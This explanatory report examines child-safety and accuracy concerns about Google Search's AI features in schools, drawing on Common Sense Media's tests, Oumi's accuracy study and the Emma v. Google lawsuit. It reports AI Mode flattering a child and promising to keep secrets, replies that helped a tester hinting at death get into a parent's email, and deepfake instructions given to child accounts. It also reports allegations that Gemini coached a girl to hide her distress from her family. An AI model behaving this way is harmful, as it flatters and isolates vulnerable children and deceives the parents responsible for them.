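The protesters opposed waiting for trials because they believed the AI in Google Search was already harming children. A school board worried about pupils' imagination can spend a year gathering evidence, but it can hardly wait that long if the software puts pupils in danger. The Chicago organisers wrote on Action Network that children shouldn't have to give up their "mental health or even their life" for a public education. They cited the lawsuit Emma v. Google and the tests described in Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026). They also argued that pupils who trust the adults at school are more likely to speak up when they fear for themselves or a friend, and that software is a harmful substitute for teachers and counsellors.

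In New York, Kelly Clancy said Google's AI search had flattered her child. Pak doesn't quote the chat, so it is hard to tell whether it was fawning or just friendly. But Common Sense Media's researchers got replies in a similar tone from AI Mode, including "I am always available whenever you want to chat" and a promise that a secret was "completely safe here".

### Common Sense Media's tests

Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, researchers at the group's Youth AI Safety Institute entered more than 2,600 prompts into AI Overviews and AI Mode. They used parent-managed home accounts for imaginary children aged 11 and 15, with Google's filter for explicit material switched on. Age made no meaningful difference, so they combined the results. School accounts may behave differently, and many schools add their own filters.

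The researchers gave AI Mode 180 homework assignments, half mathematics problem sets and half humanities essays, and it completed all of them. They don't say how much of the work was correct. Google sends any search with a photo or file attached to AI Mode, so a pupil who searches with a photo of a worksheet can get it done without choosing to use a chatbot.

The researchers also wrote prompts that a child in trouble might type. The table shows how often each feature offered a hotline or advised medical help.

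| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All clear signs of crisis (214 prompts for each feature) | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

AI Overviews therefore missed about 90 of the 214 clear cases, and some of the replies were worse than no reply. When one tester hinted that they would soon be dead and asked how a parent could get into their email, the AI Overview explained the account settings. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. They also gave the children's accounts instructions for making deepfakes, and did so more consistently when the tester called it a school project.

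The institute expects a product to respond properly to at least 95% of clear crises. AI Mode met that standard for suicidal thoughts, which is awkward for the protesters because Emma's family blames AI Mode. However, a tester who types a few messages can't reproduce a conversation that goes on for months. The researchers also found that AI Mode carried on chatting after a child disclosed a crisis, whereas Google's Gemini chatbot tries to refer the child to a person.

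### The "unacceptable risk" rating

Common Sense Media gave Google Search's AI features its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". A product gets this rating if a severe harm happens often enough, however well it performs otherwise. Google's features did well in some areas, such as turning down romantic advances from a child.

The rating also reflects whether anyone can switch the features off. The institute had rated Gemini one level better, partly because schools and parents can block it. In July, four months before the rallies, it recommended that Google add AI Overviews and AI Mode to the controls for school accounts and leave both off by default for minors, which would give them AI-free search by default. Google's November switch fell well short of this because it turns off the whole of Search, and schools could already block the site.

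Google rejected the findings. It complained that the researchers tested "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). It also said that many of the results were not reproducible, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*.

Google has a point about the percentages. The researchers wrote the prompts and decided which of them called for a hotline, so 58% is not the share of distressed children whom an AI Overview would direct to help. Google's objections are weaker against the individual answers, because children in distress often write ambiguously. The researchers had also found that 43% of history questions got materially different answers when repeated word for word, so a child could read a bad answer that might well not reappear when Google looked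 for it.

Google saw a draft before publication and told the institute it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The institute had not checked those changes when it published, so the current failure rates may be lower. The institute takes money from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, so its verdict does not obviously stem from hostility to the industry.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

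In her report on the Chicago protest, Eng wrote that AI answers are inaccurate about 10% of the time. The figure comes from an analysis by Oumi, an AI start-up, that The New York Times commissioned and published in April 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to a newer model, Gemini 3.

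*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI built to test AI models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, tried again if no AI Overview appeared, and took a screenshot. One AI model compared the Overview's answer with the known answer, and another checked whether the cited pages supported each statement. People then checked a small sample of those judgements.

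The Times reported 4,326 searches, but Webb's breakdown for February covers only 1,609 AI Overviews because Oumi dropped those whose cited passages it couldn't locate. A sample of 1,609 still gives the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the dropped Overviews were as accurate as the rest.

Oumi also found that only 39% of the AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited, a result that may matter more to teachers. A pupil who opens the sources, as her teacher tells her to, will often find that they don't contain everything in the summary. The Times also reported that unsupported answers rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Those percentages match a comparison in Webb's post that covers just 158 questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

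Ned Adriance, a Google spokesman, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The errors probably make little difference. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual result on Google's own corrected version of the test.

Adriance's other objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes them harder than most questions. One of Oumi's questions was what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while a seventh-grader is more likely to ask about a school topic such as mitochondria.

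Pupils also ask worse questions than Oumi did, and one who half remembers what her teacher said could easily ask a question that assumes something false. Common Sense Media found that AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time on plain facts such as who holds an office, which is close to Oumi's result. But when a question contained a false assumption, the answers treated it as true about half the time. When asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student privacy that never happened, an AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant.

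### What the error rate means for a class

Suppose 30 pupils each ask five questions and read an AI Overview every time. With an error rate of 10%, the class would get:

30 × 5 × 0.1 = 15 wrong answers

If the errors fall at random, the chance that any one pupil gets at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

About 12 of the 30 would therefore read something false.

This is only a rough guide, mainly because schoolwork is usually easier than SimpleQA. If AI Overviews got 2% of a class's questions wrong, the class would see three wrong answers instead of 15. Some searches also don't produce an AI Overview. On the other hand, Oumi checked only the fact the question asked for, so a summary counted as correct even if it was wrong about something else.

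The errors would also tend to cluster. If the whole class had the same five questions and Google gave everyone the same answers, the class would still get 15 wrong answers on average, but it would have a 59% chance of getting none. Otherwise, all 30 pupils would make the same mistake, which a teacher is more likely to notice than a mistake in one pupil's essay. Google often answers the same question differently, so a real class would fall somewhere between this case and one where the errors were random.

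A wrong answer also does less damage if the reader doubts it. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026), an AI reporter, admits that she usually trusts whatever the AI tells her, and twelve-year-olds are unlikely to be more sceptical than she is.

### Emma v. Google

The parents of a 13-year-old girl from North Carolina, called "Emma" in court papers, have sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in California. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, describes the lawsuit as the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks.

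Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) summarises the complaint, whose claims no court has assessed. According to the family, Emma was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness. She began using AI Mode heavily on her school Chromebook in December 2025, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The family alleges that Gemini, the model behind AI Mode, convinced her that she had major psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide, coached her to hide her distress from her family and helped her plan her funeral.

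On 17 March, monitoring software from another company flagged a document on her school account. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier and who warned the girl's parents. Her father intervened that evening. The complaint states that Google's products never sent an alert.

Surveillance software raised the alarm, which is uncomfortable for the protesters because they object to schools' surveillance of pupils. But the case also supports what the Chicago organisers said about counsellors. The school had set up the software so badly that its warning went to someone who no longer worked there, and the warning helped only because that person acted on it.

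#### When the family sued

The family most likely filed the lawsuit on Monday 2 November, the day before Google published its new terms for schools. If so, the suit was not a response to those terms. AFP gives Monday as the filing date, as does a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Bot Mutiny also gives Monday 2 November, with a case number, and says that the lawyers announced the suit on Wednesday. The lawyers' page dates the suit to Wednesday 4 November, and the Chicago organisers wrote that it was Thursday 5 November.

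#### The legal claims

The family's main claim is that Gemini is a defective product. Under California law, they can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, they can show that its design caused the injury, and Google must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The family also claims that Google failed to warn of the danger, was negligent and concealed what it knew.

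Google may argue that a chatbot's words are not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Google was also a defendant, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case.

The lawyers support the claim of concealment by citing KORA, a non-profit research project that gave Gemini 3 Flash failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handles young people's mental health. Google released that model in December 2025. The lawyers allege that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin knew it was dangerous. KORA's marks are some evidence of danger, but they don't show what the executives knew before the release.

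The hardest claim to prove may be that the chatbot made Emma ill. Depression often begins in the early teens, and a girl might turn to a chatbot because she is already unhappy. The lawyers stress that her crisis began in the same month as her heavy use, but that timing fits both explanations. In one message she asked how to stop her "addiction of asking ai random questions", which suggests that she found it hard to stop but doesn't explain why she became ill. Full transcripts would be better evidence. According to the complaint, Google gives these to people with ordinary accounts but withholds them for pupils' accounts, so parents and schools can't see what the chatbot told a child. If that is true, Google could fix it whatever the court decides.

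The family also relies on a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it covers only chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship. Google will presumably reply that AI Mode is a search tool. The tone Clancy complained about could weaken that reply, because a search tool does not need to promise a child that it is always available to chat.

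#### Google's answer

*Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я підлітка* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google spokesman José Castañeda said the company was reviewing the claims. He added that Search had for years shown hotline information to people who might be in crisis, and that Google had built the same protections into its AI features. According to Common Sense Media's figures, those protections worked fairly well in AI Mode and poorly in AI Overviews, though it ran the tests months after Emma's conversations.

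The case has barely begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers, and arguments about whether the claims can proceed usually take months. The parents' class action, covered in *Google's push for AI in schools sparks class action suit from parents* (Washenko, 2026), is a separate case.

### What ordinary search would have shown

These failures need to be compared with what pupils would have found through search without AI. The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't test whether people would have got better answers that way.

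The AI Overview errors reported in the Times article suggest that pupils would sometimes do better with only the links. One AI Overview claimed there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's page, which listed him. Another said there were no credible reports that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, directly above a news story about his death. A pupil with only the links would probably have got both right. The links would have helped less with the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986, and the Wikipedia page it cited gave both years.

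Common Sense Media found that 29% of the AI features' citations came from forums, social media and other sites where anyone can post. Search without AI would still return those pages, along with many other poor sources, but a pupil might notice that she was reading Reddit, especially if a librarian had taught her to look.

The difference is greater for homework. A pupil using ordinary search can find an essay to copy, but she has to look for one that fits the question, and she can't photograph a sheet of problems and have them all solved.

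For a child in crisis, it is less clear whether ordinary search is safer than AI Mode. The institute considers the hotline box in Google's ordinary results safer than an AI-written reply, but it didn't measure how often the box appears when the AI is off. Links can also be unsafe. When a tester wrote about feeling like a burden to the family, AI Mode gave no answer and listed web pages, including two forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Ordinary search could have shown the same pages. AI Mode might do better than ordinary search for a single worrying search, since it offered help in 96% of the tests on suicidal thoughts.

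Emma's case is different because her conversation with the AI allegedly lasted months. Ordinary search could have led her to harmful pages, but it couldn't have discussed her supposed disorders with her or coached her on what to hide from her parents. If the allegations are true, AI-free search would have kept that conversation off her school laptop, though she might have found another chatbot on a phone.

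A school could get much of that protection by removing AI Mode and keeping AI Overviews, as Los Angeles did at first. Google's planned setting with Guided Learning might also work, if the tutor does not discuss a pupil's private life. But since May 2026 every AI Overview has had a box underneath for follow-up questions that opens AI Mode, so Google would have to remove that box too.
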